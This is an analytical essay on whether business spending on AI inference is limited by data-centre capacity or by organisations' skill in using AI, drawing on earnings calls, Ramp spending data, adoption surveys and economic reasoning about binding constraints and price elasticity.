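# What limits business spending on AI inference: the supply of computing or the ability of organisations to use it

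## The two positions and the background they need

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Most businesses don't own the models they use or the computers that run them. They pay an AI company, a cloud provider or a software maker for inference, which the seller usually measures in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. People who follow this market disagree about what limits this spending. One side thinks businesses want more tokens from the best models than the world's data centres can produce. The other thinks most organisations don't yet know how to use tokens profitably, so extra computing capacity would attract few extra buyers.

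On the selling side, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly AI data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Customers of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), have signed contracts for $578 billion of services still to come, according to the October earnings call (reported in 鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Those customers include the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

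The typical buyer spends little on AI. Ramp (2026), a company that runs corporate cards and bill payments, publishes monthly figures from more than 85,000 American businesses. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for AI, and the median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee. The top 1% spent $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. A cloud executive who talks to the top 1% and a consultant who talks to the median firm could form opposite views of the market, even if both describe their customers accurately.

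### Tokens and what they cost

When a user sends a request, software splits the text into tokens. Input tokens are everything the model receives, including the question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are what it generates. A model can process input tokens in parallel, but it generates output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. An output token therefore occupies a chip for longer than an input token, and providers usually charge several times as much for it.

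The cost of using AI varies widely by task. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which are invented but realistic prices. Summarising a 10,000-word contract (about 13,000 tokens) in 500 words would cost about eight cents. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, can cost far more because the software sends it the history of the task so far at every step. If the agent takes 100 steps, with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens at each, the bill comes to $27.50. Through caching, providers offer a discount on text they have just processed, and a 90% discount on all the input would cut the bill to $5. Even then, four such tasks would cost more than the median paying firm on Ramp spends per employee in a month.

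Frontier models, the most capable on sale at a given time, cost more per token. They are generally larger, so each token takes more computation and memory, and a given chip can serve fewer customers. Many also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, which the customer pays for as output. A company whose model has few equals can also charge a margin that it would lose once several rivals caught up. The same data centre can produce far fewer tokens from a frontier model than from a small one, and the supply view is about the capacity to run frontier models.

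List prices are also a poor guide to what customers pay. Ramp put the average price across OpenAI and Anthropic at $0.56 per million tokens in the week ending October 23, 2026. This is far below the hypothetical prices above, probably because of caching and because customers send much of their work to cheaper models. Compared with the same week a month earlier, token volume rose 37.1% but spending rose only 8.9%. These figures cover only firms that use Ramp's token-tracking product, a narrower group than its full sample. Spending is price times quantity, so evidence about price or quantity alone does not show how spending changed.

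### How a business pays, and whom

A firm can pay by subscription, a fixed fee per user or "seat", normally with a cap on use. Or it can pay by the token, so that its bill rises with use. Subscription spending is harder to interpret, because it includes fees for people who never log in, and users who hit the cap may want more than the figures show. The median firm on Ramp appears to pay by the seat. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* compared that firm's spending, then $11.38 per employee a month, to the cost of one seat on an enterprise ChatGPT or Claude plan.

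TechInformed reported Ramp's finding that the median business paying by usage spends about 11 times more a year on AI built into other products than one paying only by seat. Metered billing may not be the cause, since firms with heavy use have the most reason to switch from a flat fee. Sellers are nonetheless moving towards metered billing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that the number of Copilot customers consuming metered credits had grown more than 75% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He argued that metered agents open up "business-funded demand", money that a department spends because it can tie the cost to a result.

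Businesses buy tokens in three main ways. They can buy directly from a model company, either as seats or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. They can go through a cloud provider. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to competing models under one set of security controls, and Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects most customers to use several models. They can also buy a product that includes tokens, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work or Cursor for writing code. The software maker often buys these tokens from a model company and resells them, so adding the customer's payment to the software maker's counts some of the money twice.

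### The case that computing is the limit

Cloud executives have repeatedly argued on earnings calls that supply is the limit. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told analysts on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that "I do expect to go through the year in a supply-constrained way." In April he said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand". *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the company's capital budget in July and said "we will still not have enough capacity to meet all the demand" in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. By late October AWS had sold its capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy said customers were also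 quickly taking up the chips it was still installing.

The shortage has also spread beyond AI chips. The investor Tunguz collected executives' remarks over the year to February 2026. The first came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was "out of GPUs", the processors that run most AI models. By October 2025 Nadella was worried about chips sitting in inventory because there weren't enough powered buildings to plug them into. In the last remark, Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted "no relief until 2028". Tunguz concluded that inference prices would rise and that companies would have to ration the best models among departments, with software engineers probably getting the most.

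The strongest argument that supply is the limit is that the best models already do work worth more than their tokens cost, so customers order more than sellers can deliver. New capacity sells as fast as it comes into service, which means spending can grow only as fast as data centres do. Microsoft provides the closest thing to a test of that last step. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that engineers had freed up constrained computing and directed it to Foundry, the platform on which Microsoft sells models to businesses. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that growth at Azure, the company's cloud business, rose from 43% to 48%, that tokens from high-quality models sold at higher prices than Microsoft had expected, and that Hood said customers still wanted more than it could supply. This is what one would expect if supply were the limit, although the explanation comes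 from Microsoft's own management.

All these people sell computing or the parts that go into it. Jassy also has to defend a budget that, by D'Innocenzio's account, took Amazon's free cash flow to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, and strong demand is his best defence. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the remarks as salesmanship, because shareholders can sue over false statements on an earnings call, and a company that did not believe in the demand would be unlikely to spend this much to meet it.

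A bigger difficulty is that the demand the executives describe includes more than businesses' demand for inference. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February that just over half of the company's machine-learning computing for 2026 would go to the cloud business. The rest serves Google itself. In April she spoke of "unprecedented internal and external demand". EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Pichai has since confirmed that research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gets first claim on capacity even where this limits near-term cloud sales. Among outside customers, AI companies buy computing to train models as well as to run them. The executives' statements are therefore good evidence that computing is scarce, but weaker evidence that an insurer or a hospital would buy more inference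 if it could.

### The case that organisations are the limit

The research and advisory firm Forrester takes the opposing view in *The Real AI Bottleneck Is Organizational Reinvention, Not Computing Power*. It accepts that current AI delivers a great deal on individual tasks, but argues that a company earns more only once it has rebuilt its process around the faster step. That is slow human work that no AI provider can do for it, so returns depend "almost entirely" on a firm's capacity to reinvent itself. Forrester expects the technology to get better and cheaper whatever any one customer does, but does not think the organisation will inevitably improve too.

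This claim is about returns, but it also bears on spending, because a firm that gets little from its tokens will not buy many more. Forrester makes this connection when it advises executives to "scale transformation capabilities before increasing technology spend". A client who follows that advice will hold spending down even if there is no shortage of chips.

*The AI Absorption Problem*, by an adviser who writes as unhypedai, describes how organisations lose the gains from AI. Faster drafting gives reviewers more drafts to check, so the queue moves to legal, compliance or a manager's inbox. The essay also quotes Anthropic, from a briefing on financial services, as saying the gap is in "the actual organisation's ability to digest and absorb it". This is a notable concession from a company that sells tokens, though the quotation is second-hand.

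Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) offers this side survey evidence from 20,000 workers in ten countries who already use AI. Microsoft wrote that in many cases people are ready to use AI but the systems around them are not. In its analysis, organisational factors such as culture and support from managers accounted for 67% of the impact that workers reported from AI, against 32% for individual mindset and behaviour. Only 26% of respondents thought their leaders were clearly and consistently aligned on AI.

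The survey's evidence is weaker than the slogan suggests. It measured impact by what workers reported about themselves, including whether AI made them feel more in control, and the same workers rated their employers. Someone who is happy at work may well score both highly. Microsoft also sorted respondents by skill and by how ready their organisation was. Only 10% were skilled people in unready organisations, the group the slogan describes, while 16% scored low on both measures and about half fell in the middle. The survey excluded people who never use AI at work, so it cannot show why they don't.

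Those who hold this view also have a commercial interest in it. Forrester and unhypedai recommend organisational change and sell advice on it. Microsoft (2026) presented the survey's findings alongside Microsoft 365 Copilot, its own product for changing how offices work. Microsoft has argued both sides, as Hood said in October that the company was short of computing and the Work Trend Index found in May that organisations were unready. Both can be true if the customers waiting for Azure are mostly different from those whose managers have not yet worked out what to use AI for.

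### What "demand" means here

A phrase like "the bottleneck is demand for high-quality tokens" can describe either position. In economics, demand is the quantity customers will buy at a given price, not the quantity that would benefit them.

Suppose that at today's price businesses want 100 units of inference and data centres can supply 80. Sellers sell 80, and the limit is supply. Better-trained staff might raise demand to 120, which would lengthen the queue or push up the price, but sales would stay at 80. Now suppose businesses want only 60. Sellers sell 60, a quarter of the capacity stands idle, and adding chips would not increase sales. If businesses want so little because they lack the skill to use more, the skill shortage shows up as low demand. A firm has a large need but a small demand if it could profit from ten times as many tokens after a reorganisation but doesn't know how to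 carry one out. The word "capacity" is also ambiguous, since cloud companies use it for data centres and Forrester uses it for people.

### Who needs the answer

Investors have the most immediate stake in which view is right. Vellante (2026) argued in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* that the danger of an AI bubble bursting grows if the supply of computing catches up before businesses have learned to make money from it, and named 2029 as the year of highest risk. A new data centre fills up with paying customers if the supply view is right, but may open just as the backlog of demand disappears if the capability view is right.

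The two positions lead to contradictory advice for managers. If Tunguz is right, they should secure access early and decide which teams get the expensive models. If Forrester is right, a firm should spend first on redesigning work, and one that rushes to reserve tokens will pay for capacity it cannot use.

The answer mainly affects how quickly forecasters should expect AI to change the economy. If the supply of computing is the limit, the pace would depend on chips, power and buildings, whose construction schedules forecasters can look up. The pace would instead depend on how quickly firms change their habits if the limit is their ability to use AI. The precedents for that are less encouraging because, as Vellante noted, the gains from personal computers and the internet were not always immediate.

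## What it means for a constraint to bind

A constraint on how much businesses spend on inference binds if loosening it slightly would change that spending while everything else stayed the same. Suppose the world's data centres could produce 1% more tokens tomorrow, for the same customers at the same prices. Computing capacity is binding if businesses would buy the extra tokens, but not if the tokens would go unsold. Human capability covers workers' skill with AI, the organisation's ability to redesign work around it, and the time staff have to direct and check it. It likewise binds if a small improvement in any of these would raise spending.

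A problem can be serious without binding. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) made this point in *Growth Diagnostics* about developing countries, whose governments often face long lists of recommended reforms. They argued that a government should start with the reform that would do most for growth, which may not be the one that removes the largest distortion. For example, a country might have very high taxes on borrowing from abroad, but abolishing them would add almost nothing to growth if businesses there had little wish to invest. Likewise, Microsoft found that few workers think their leaders are aligned on AI. This is a real problem, but better leadership might not raise spending at a company whose engineers already hit their quota every afternoon.

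Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, argued that a lack of skills holds growth back only when skills are scarcer than the other things an economy needs to use them. Ghana greatly expanded schooling after 1970, yet its income per person stagnated. Thailand made the least progress on schooling of the countries they compared, but its income boomed.

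A shadow price measures how tightly a constraint binds. It is the gain from having one more unit of a limited resource, and it is zero if there is some to spare. Mathematically, it is a Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook page *Optimization with an equality constraint* describes as the rate at which the best attainable result changes as the limit changes.

Suppose a firm pays $10 for a unit of tokens and does work worth $14 with it, but the seller won't supply any more. Another unit at that price would add $4 to the firm's profit, so the shadow price is $4, and the firm should pay up to $4 on top of the usual $10. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that the definition people often use, the most one should pay for another unit, can lead to bad decisions because the calculation may already include the unit's normal cost. A manager who took $4 for the full price would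 turn down extra tokens at $12 and miss out on $2 of profit per unit.

### Two firms with different limits

The number of tokens a firm uses is the smaller of two amounts: what the seller will supply to it (S) and what it wants (W). The amount it wants depends on the price (p), its skill (h), the quality of the models (q) and its budget (b):

tokens used = min(S, W(p, h, q, b))

spending = p × tokens used

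In an invented example, firm A could use 100 units of tokens, but the seller allots it only 60. The seller also allots 60 to firm B, which can use only 5. The table shows what happens if the seller doubles both allotments, if both firms double the amount they have the skill to use, or if both happen.

| Change | Firm A uses | Firm B uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Capacity doubles | 100 | 5 | 105 |
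| Skill doubles | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Both double | 120 | 10 | 130 |

Doubling capacity alone helps only firm A, and doubling skill alone helps only firm B. Once firm A's allotment reaches 120, it has 20 units to spare, and its own ability to use tokens becomes the limit. Doubling skill as well lets firm A use those 20 units, so doing both adds 65 units, 20 more than the separate gains of 40 and 5 combined.

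The answer for the whole market depends on the mix of firms. With one of each, doubling capacity raises total spending by 62% and doubling skill raises it by 8%, so an analyst who saw only the total would call this a supply problem. With eight firms like B for every firm like A, doubling either capacity or skill raises the total from 100 to 140, and an analyst could not tell from the total that eight firms in nine lack skill. Real spending is far more concentrated. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. A total weighted by spending therefore mostly reflects those firms, whether they are limited by capacity or skill.

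In the example, firm B leaves 55 units unused while firm A is 40 short, but the seller may be unable to move the spare units across. Firm B's allotment may be on a smaller model that can't do firm A's work, or its spare capacity may come at night, when firm A's staff are asleep. Zhu (2026) explains in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* that timing matters because nobody can store an unused hour of a chip's time. Loading a large model onto chips can also take minutes, so sellers must keep enough copies running for the busiest hour. On one marketplace, the busiest hour had 2.6 times the volume of the quietest. Zhu calculated that chips sized for that peak would be 69% busy on average, or 63% with a modest safety margin. A seller could therefore have a third of its capacity idle over the day and still turn customers away on a busy afternoon. Capacity would bind in the afternoon and have a shadow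 price of zero at night.

### Why more tokens can mean less spending

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price changes by 1%. Suppose customers buy 100 units at $10 each, for a total of $1,000, and the price then falls 20% to $8. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy about 10% more and spending falls to $880. If it is 2, they buy about 40% more and spending rises to $1,120. Customers use more tokens in both cases, but a price cut raises spending only if the elasticity is above one.

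A shortage of chips does not necessarily hold spending down, because adding chips can reduce spending even if they are all used. Suppose customers spend $1,000 on tokens, sellers add 10% to their capacity, and the price falls until the extra tokens are sold. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price has to fall by about 20%, and total spending drops to $880. If the elasticity is 2, a 5% price cut is enough, and spending rises to $1,045. Staff training that made customers want more tokens would raise spending in either case, because customers would bid up the price of a fixed supply.

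The result is different if sellers keep the price at $10 and ration tokens. Firm A spends more as soon as its allotment goes up, and training its staff doesn't change its bill. A price cut would lower its bill, even if its demand were very sensitive to price, because it couldn't buy any more tokens. The claim that computing limits *spending* is therefore true only if sellers ration at a fixed price or demand responds strongly to price.

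How strongly demand responds to price is uncertain. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models and the companies that host them. They compared hosts selling the same open model, one that any company can run, and their better-controlled estimates of the price elasticity were 1.08 and 1.11. The figure for total demand should be smaller, because a customer who switches to a cheaper host adds to that host's sales without using more tokens overall. They concluded that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but left open the possibility of a larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide how much to use the models.

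*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also uses OpenRouter data and finds an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median version of a model. This is probably too low. Expensive versions may have advantages that the data don't capture, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A seller facing an elasticity of 0.7 could also earn more by raising its price, and presumably would. Both estimates come from developers who pay by the token and can leave at any time. Large companies with negotiated contracts may behave differently.

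The growth in usage is no guide to the elasticity. In Zhang and colleagues' data, OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price paid fell by 17% a year. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have to be about 19, which isn't credible. Most of the growth must have come from things that raise demand at any given price, such as better models, new users and agents.

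### What "demand exceeds supply" can mean

A shortage of computing can last only if something keeps the price from rising. Otherwise, sellers can raise the price until customers want no more than is available, and everyone willing to pay that price gets served without waiting. Computing would still be scarce, and more chips would still mean more tokens.

AI companies seem reluctant to change their posted prices. Demirer and colleagues weighted prices by use and found that those of closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can sell, changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Zhu points out that discounts are fixed too. Sellers typically charge half price for work that can wait, whether their chips are busy or idle, and otherwise manage demand with rate limits and queues. The posted price therefore understates how scarce computing is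 at busy times. Santos and Hani describe the same problem with subsidised electricity, where the tariff is a poor measure of what power is worth to a factory that keeps losing it.

The effective price, which is the average customers pay per million tokens, can change a lot while every list price stays the same, because a company can charge more or less for its next model and customers can switch to a cheaper one. In the Ramp data that Roytburg reported, the effective price fell 41% between March and September 2026. How large a shortage fixed list prices could sustain therefore depends on how easily customers can substitute one model for another.

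When a cloud executive with a waiting list says that demand exceeds supply, they mean that customers want more computing than is available at today's price. Others use the phrase for a forecast. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares growth in the world's computing capacity with growth in demand for tokens, at current prices and for models of a fixed size. If demand grows faster, Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. That could happen without anyone joining a queue. The average price could even fall, because it includes what customers pay after moving to small models.

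### Two other limits

Firms may also buy few tokens because they aren't willing to pay for more. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber spent its entire AI budget in the first four months of the year and has since capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Its staff clearly knew how to use tokens, and a spending cap would be pointless if the supplier were already turning them away. It is less clear whether they used the tokens profitably. If the extra tokens were worth less than they cost, Uber was right to stop, and it would buy more if the price fell or its staff used tokens more productively. If they were worth more, the budget was the limit, and a larger one would have raised both spending and profit.

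The last possible constraint is what the models can do. A firm will not buy tokens for a task that every model fails, however well trained its staff or however much computing is available. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, suggested that many valuable tasks remain out of reach for several generations of models until one can do them. It found that about 40% of the users who started on Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using the model in their fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. It is plausible that the early users stayed because the model was the first that could do their task, but they may simply have built their software around it and found it a nuisance to switch.

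Each of the four limits would have different effects. The table shows the effects expected from each limit if no other limit binds. The last column also assumes that sellers don't raise prices when demand goes up.

| What limits spending | Prices | Quotas | Idle capacity | Similar firms | Effect of training staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of computing | Rise, or stay fixed while queues grow | Sellers impose them and customers often hit them | Little at busy hours | Differ mainly in who secured capacity | Longer queues, same spending |
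| Human capability | Flat, or falling as sellers add capacity | Customers rarely reach them | Plenty, even at busy hours | Differ widely with the same tools and prices | Spending usually rises |
| Willingness to pay | Sellers discount to win business | Customers impose them on their own staff | Some, which lower prices would fill | Differ with budgets and the value of the work | Little, unless each token becomes worth more |
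| What models can do | High for new models that do more, low for the rest | Customers hit them mainly on the newest models | Mostly on older models | Alike, since they fail at the same tasks | Little until a better model arrives |

Most of these observations fit more than one row. Falling prices, for example, are some evidence against the supply view but don't distinguish between the other three. The best evidence would be an experiment that trained staff at only some firms, without changing any firm's access to models. If the trained firms then spent more, supply couldn't have been their only limit.

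Santos and Hani suggest two more clues to which constraint binds. The first is how firms try to get around it. A firm short of computing would reserve capacity in advance or pay extra for priority, which Zhu found typically costs twice the standard price. A firm short of skill would hire consultants or buy finished software that needs less of it. The second clue is where AI spreads fastest, because uses that need less of the scarce resource should do better. If skill is scarce, AI should spread fastest in products that require little skill to use, and if computing is scarce, in work that a small model can handle.

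### Two hard cases

If a firm would use more tokens after hiring an AI expert, whether skill is the limit depends on why it hasn't hired one. Suppose the expert would cost $200,000 a year and would use $50,000 of tokens. If the resulting work were worth $180,000, the firm would be right not to hire, even if tokens were free. If the work were worth $300,000, hiring would pay, so a firm that still had no expert either couldn't find one or didn't realise what it was missing. Both are limits of human capability. If the work were worth $230,000, hiring would lose money at today's token price but would pay if the tokens cost less than $30,000. Cheaper tokens and cheaper experts would then both raise spending, so both the token price and the cost of skill bind.

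The example also exposes a weakness in the definition. A tenth of an expert may be no use to a firm. If so, a small improvement in skill would have no effect and the constraint would appear not to bind, even though a whole expert would transform the firm. For changes that come in large steps, it makes more sense to compare the effect of the whole step with that of spending the same money on something else.

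The opposite problem arises when skill reduces the number of tokens a firm needs for each task. Suppose a firm does 100 tasks a month at 10 units of tokens each, and training teaches its staff to write shorter requests and use cheaper models where they are good enough. If this halves the tokens per task, the firm's monthly use falls from 1,000 units to 500 unless it finds another 100 tasks worth doing. More skill has lowered its spending, so a lack of skill was not holding spending down, although it may well have limited what the firm got for its money. If the seller had been rationing the firm to 1,000 units while another 100 tasks were waiting, the same training would have let it do twice as much work for the same bill.

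Something like this may already be happening. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that companies are setting defaults that steer employees from frontier models to cheaper ones that also perform well. Such a company may be getting better at using AI while spending less on it, and a researcher who measured skill by spending per employee would record a decline.

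## How many businesses use AI and which ones pay for it

Published adoption rates for 2026 range from about a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten. The lowest is from the US Census Bureau, which found that 24.6% of American businesses used AI in the two weeks to October 4, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's chart of the Bureau's figures, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October. The highest rate is from McKinsey, which found that nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organisation, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Gallup, which surveyed employees instead of firms, reported in November that 53% of them use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily.

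| Source | Sample | What counts | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Low, if respondents overlook or discount minor uses |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses that use its cards or bill payments | A payment for an AI product that month | High, because its customers favour new technology, though it misses free use |
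| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function | High, because one team's use is enough and large organisations have many teams |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at work, by frequency | High for the 53%, which includes people who hardly use AI; both figures rely on memory |

These organisations count different things. For example, in an economy of ten firms, nine might have 10 employees each and not use AI, while the tenth has 910 employees, half of whom use it. Only 10% of firms would use AI, but 91% of workers would have an employer that uses it, and 45.5% of workers would use it themselves.

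The pattern is similar in the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. The larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the Bureau's six latest surveys and finds that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

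The share of firms that use AI is easily confused with the share of workers whose employer uses it. The Atlanta Fed (2026) wrote that 78% of US firms use AI, but Allen explains that this figure, from a survey of executives, is weighted by each firm's employment, so it estimates the share of workers.

Differences in sampling and in the unit counted can't fully explain why the surveys disagree, though Allen thinks they are probably the main reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The executives' survey, also weighted by employment and taken at about the same time, found 78%. The remaining 46 points must come mostly from who answers and how they understand the question. Executives may know more about what their firms do with AI, or may feel they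 ought to be seen using it. About a tenth of the Bureau's respondents say they don't know, which is too few to close the gap.

The measured rate depends heavily on the survey's wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and just under 10% said yes that September. It then asked about use in any business function, and the rate rose to 17.3%. Allen found that the rate for manufacturers rose by 159% between the two versions. A manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could correctly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Willison reports that the Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead. Later figures may not be comparable with the 24.6%.

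All these rates also count light and heavy use the same. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, when each occupation is counted separately, but that at least half do in only 40% of them. Daily use is growing quickly, however. Allen cites a Gallup figure for daily use of 8% in the middle of 2025, half the latest figure.

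### What Ramp can see

Ramp has the best public data on what businesses pay for AI. Its software reads the line items on customers' receipts and bills, and Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. Ramp calculates spending per employee by dividing a firm's AI payments by its headcount, leaving out firms that paid nothing. The payments cover subscriptions, API tokens, coding agents and rented AI chips, according to Kharazian (2026) in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*. Some firms rent chips to train models, so the total includes spending on training as well as inference.

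Ramp's data also leave out inference from free tools and from work that employees do on personal accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the data exclude AI features built into other software. An insurer that gets all its AI through its claims software might therefore appear to pay for none.

The sample has nearly tripled since spring 2025, when it covered about 30,000 businesses. Ramp denies that the sample consists mainly of technology start-ups. Software start-ups make up less than 10% of its active customers, and its largest customer groups include health care, construction and manufacturing. But Ramp accepts that its customers are larger than the typical American firm, grow faster and adopt new technology more readily. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that such firms might be more likely to buy AI.

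Ramp's adoption rate is much higher than the Census Bureau's. The gap also appears within industries, so Ramp's mix of industries does not explain it. The table compares Ramp's rates for September 2026 with the early May rates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Sector | Ramp | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% |
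| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% | about 14% |

The four months between the two sets of figures explain little of the gap, since the Bureau's national rate rose by only about five points from May to October. Either retailers that choose Ramp differ from other retailers, or the Bureau's respondents under-report, or both. Ramp argued in 2025 that the government was "vastly underreporting" adoption. The jump after the Bureau reworded its question suggests that Ramp was partly right, but even with the new question, the Bureau's rate is less than half of Ramp's.

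Ramp's first estimates can also change a lot. In August 2025, Ramp (2025) updated its model a month after reporting a surprise fall in adoption. A year later, it revised its estimates of AI spending per employee at the top 1% of businesses. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gave the original figure for July. A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put July at $7,976 and August at $7,205, which Fortune reported as a cut of nearly 10%. Ramp has since raised August's figure to $8,568, which is 19% above the first estimate and higher than the $7,976 for July. It may have raised July's figure again as well, so it is unclear how much of the fall was real.

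Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, including a product called Token Spend Management, so it benefits when finance directors worry about their AI bills. Kharazian says Ramp does not sell its data and that he owns no stock in any AI company. Ramp's commercial interest is a reason for more caution about its interpretations and choice of headlines than about the payment data, which come from receipts and bills.

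### How much the paying firms spend

The table shows Kharazian's figures for median spending within each group in October 2026, and what a firm with 100 employees would pay in a year at that rate.

| Firms that pay for AI | Per employee per month | 100 employees for a year | Multiple of the median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $19,584 | 1 |
| Top 10% | $801 | $961,200 | 49 |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $12.24 million | 625 |

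If the median firm reached the level of the top 10%, its bill would be 49 times as large. Total spending across the market would grow by a smaller multiple, because the median firm now contributes so little. Suppose all paying firms are the same size and, of every 100, one spends $10,200 per employee, nine spend $801 and ninety spend $16.32. Raising the ninety to $801 would multiply total spending by 4.7.

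That estimate gives the top firm only 54% of initial spending, whereas the top 1% accounts for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. If the top firm's share were 80% and the rest were split as before, total spending would still rise to 2.6 times its present level. The top 1% would have to triple its own spending to have the same effect. This arithmetic is crude, but it shows how much spending depends on whether ordinary firms come to use AI as the top tenth does.

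Ramp's 80% figure is uncertain, but sales are clearly very concentrated. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. Ramp's and YipitData's figures cover different companies and may define a customer differently. The same article reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

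Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. 许 reports that venture-backed firms among Ramp's customers spend $76 per employee a month, more than ten times as much as firms owned by private equity. Some of the top firms probably buy tokens to resell. A start-up with 20 employees that sells an AI product to a million people would have very high spending per employee because it has so many customers, so the figure would be a poor measure of how well its employees use AI. An ordinary firm could become excellent at using AI and still spend far less per employee.

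Such spending also depends on investors. 许 gives the example of Coatue, an investment firm that has invested in both Anthropic and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor's maker buys tokens from Anthropic. If venture funding dried up, companies like this would have to cut their token bills, even if their ability to use AI and the supply of computing had not changed.

Since an earlier 2026 edition of the index, monthly AI spending per employee has risen by about $2,750 (37%) for the top 1% of firms and by $4.94 (43%) for the median firm. For the top 10%, it has risen by 31%. Ramp's sample grew over the same months, so small differences between these percentages mean little. Kharazian calls growth outside the top 1% "relatively sluggish", which is true in dollars, but there is no sign that the median firm is falling further behind in percentage terms.

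### Slower growth since the summer

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, put enterprise spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier. That is average growth of about 12% a month. By comparison, the firms in Ramp's top 1% raised spending per employee by 14.1% in one month earlier in 2026.

Growth has been far slower since July. 许 reports that spending on tokens barely grew in August or September, and that its record in early October was only 1.5% above August's peak. Kharazian reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October as a whole. The 8.9% rise that Ramp recorded between single weeks in September and October was therefore a poor guide to the month. Token spending grew 0.6% in November, falling 6.2% at OpenAI and rising 5.5% at Anthropic, so some customers may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

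Holidays explain part of the slowdown, since many engineers take time off in August and Thanksgiving falls in November. Spending per employee fell in November for the top 1%, the top 10% and the median firm, although these first estimates may be revised, as August's were. Falling token prices explain another part, since the volume of tokens kept rising much faster than spending. Firms are still finding uses for AI, but the extra use brings sellers little extra revenue.

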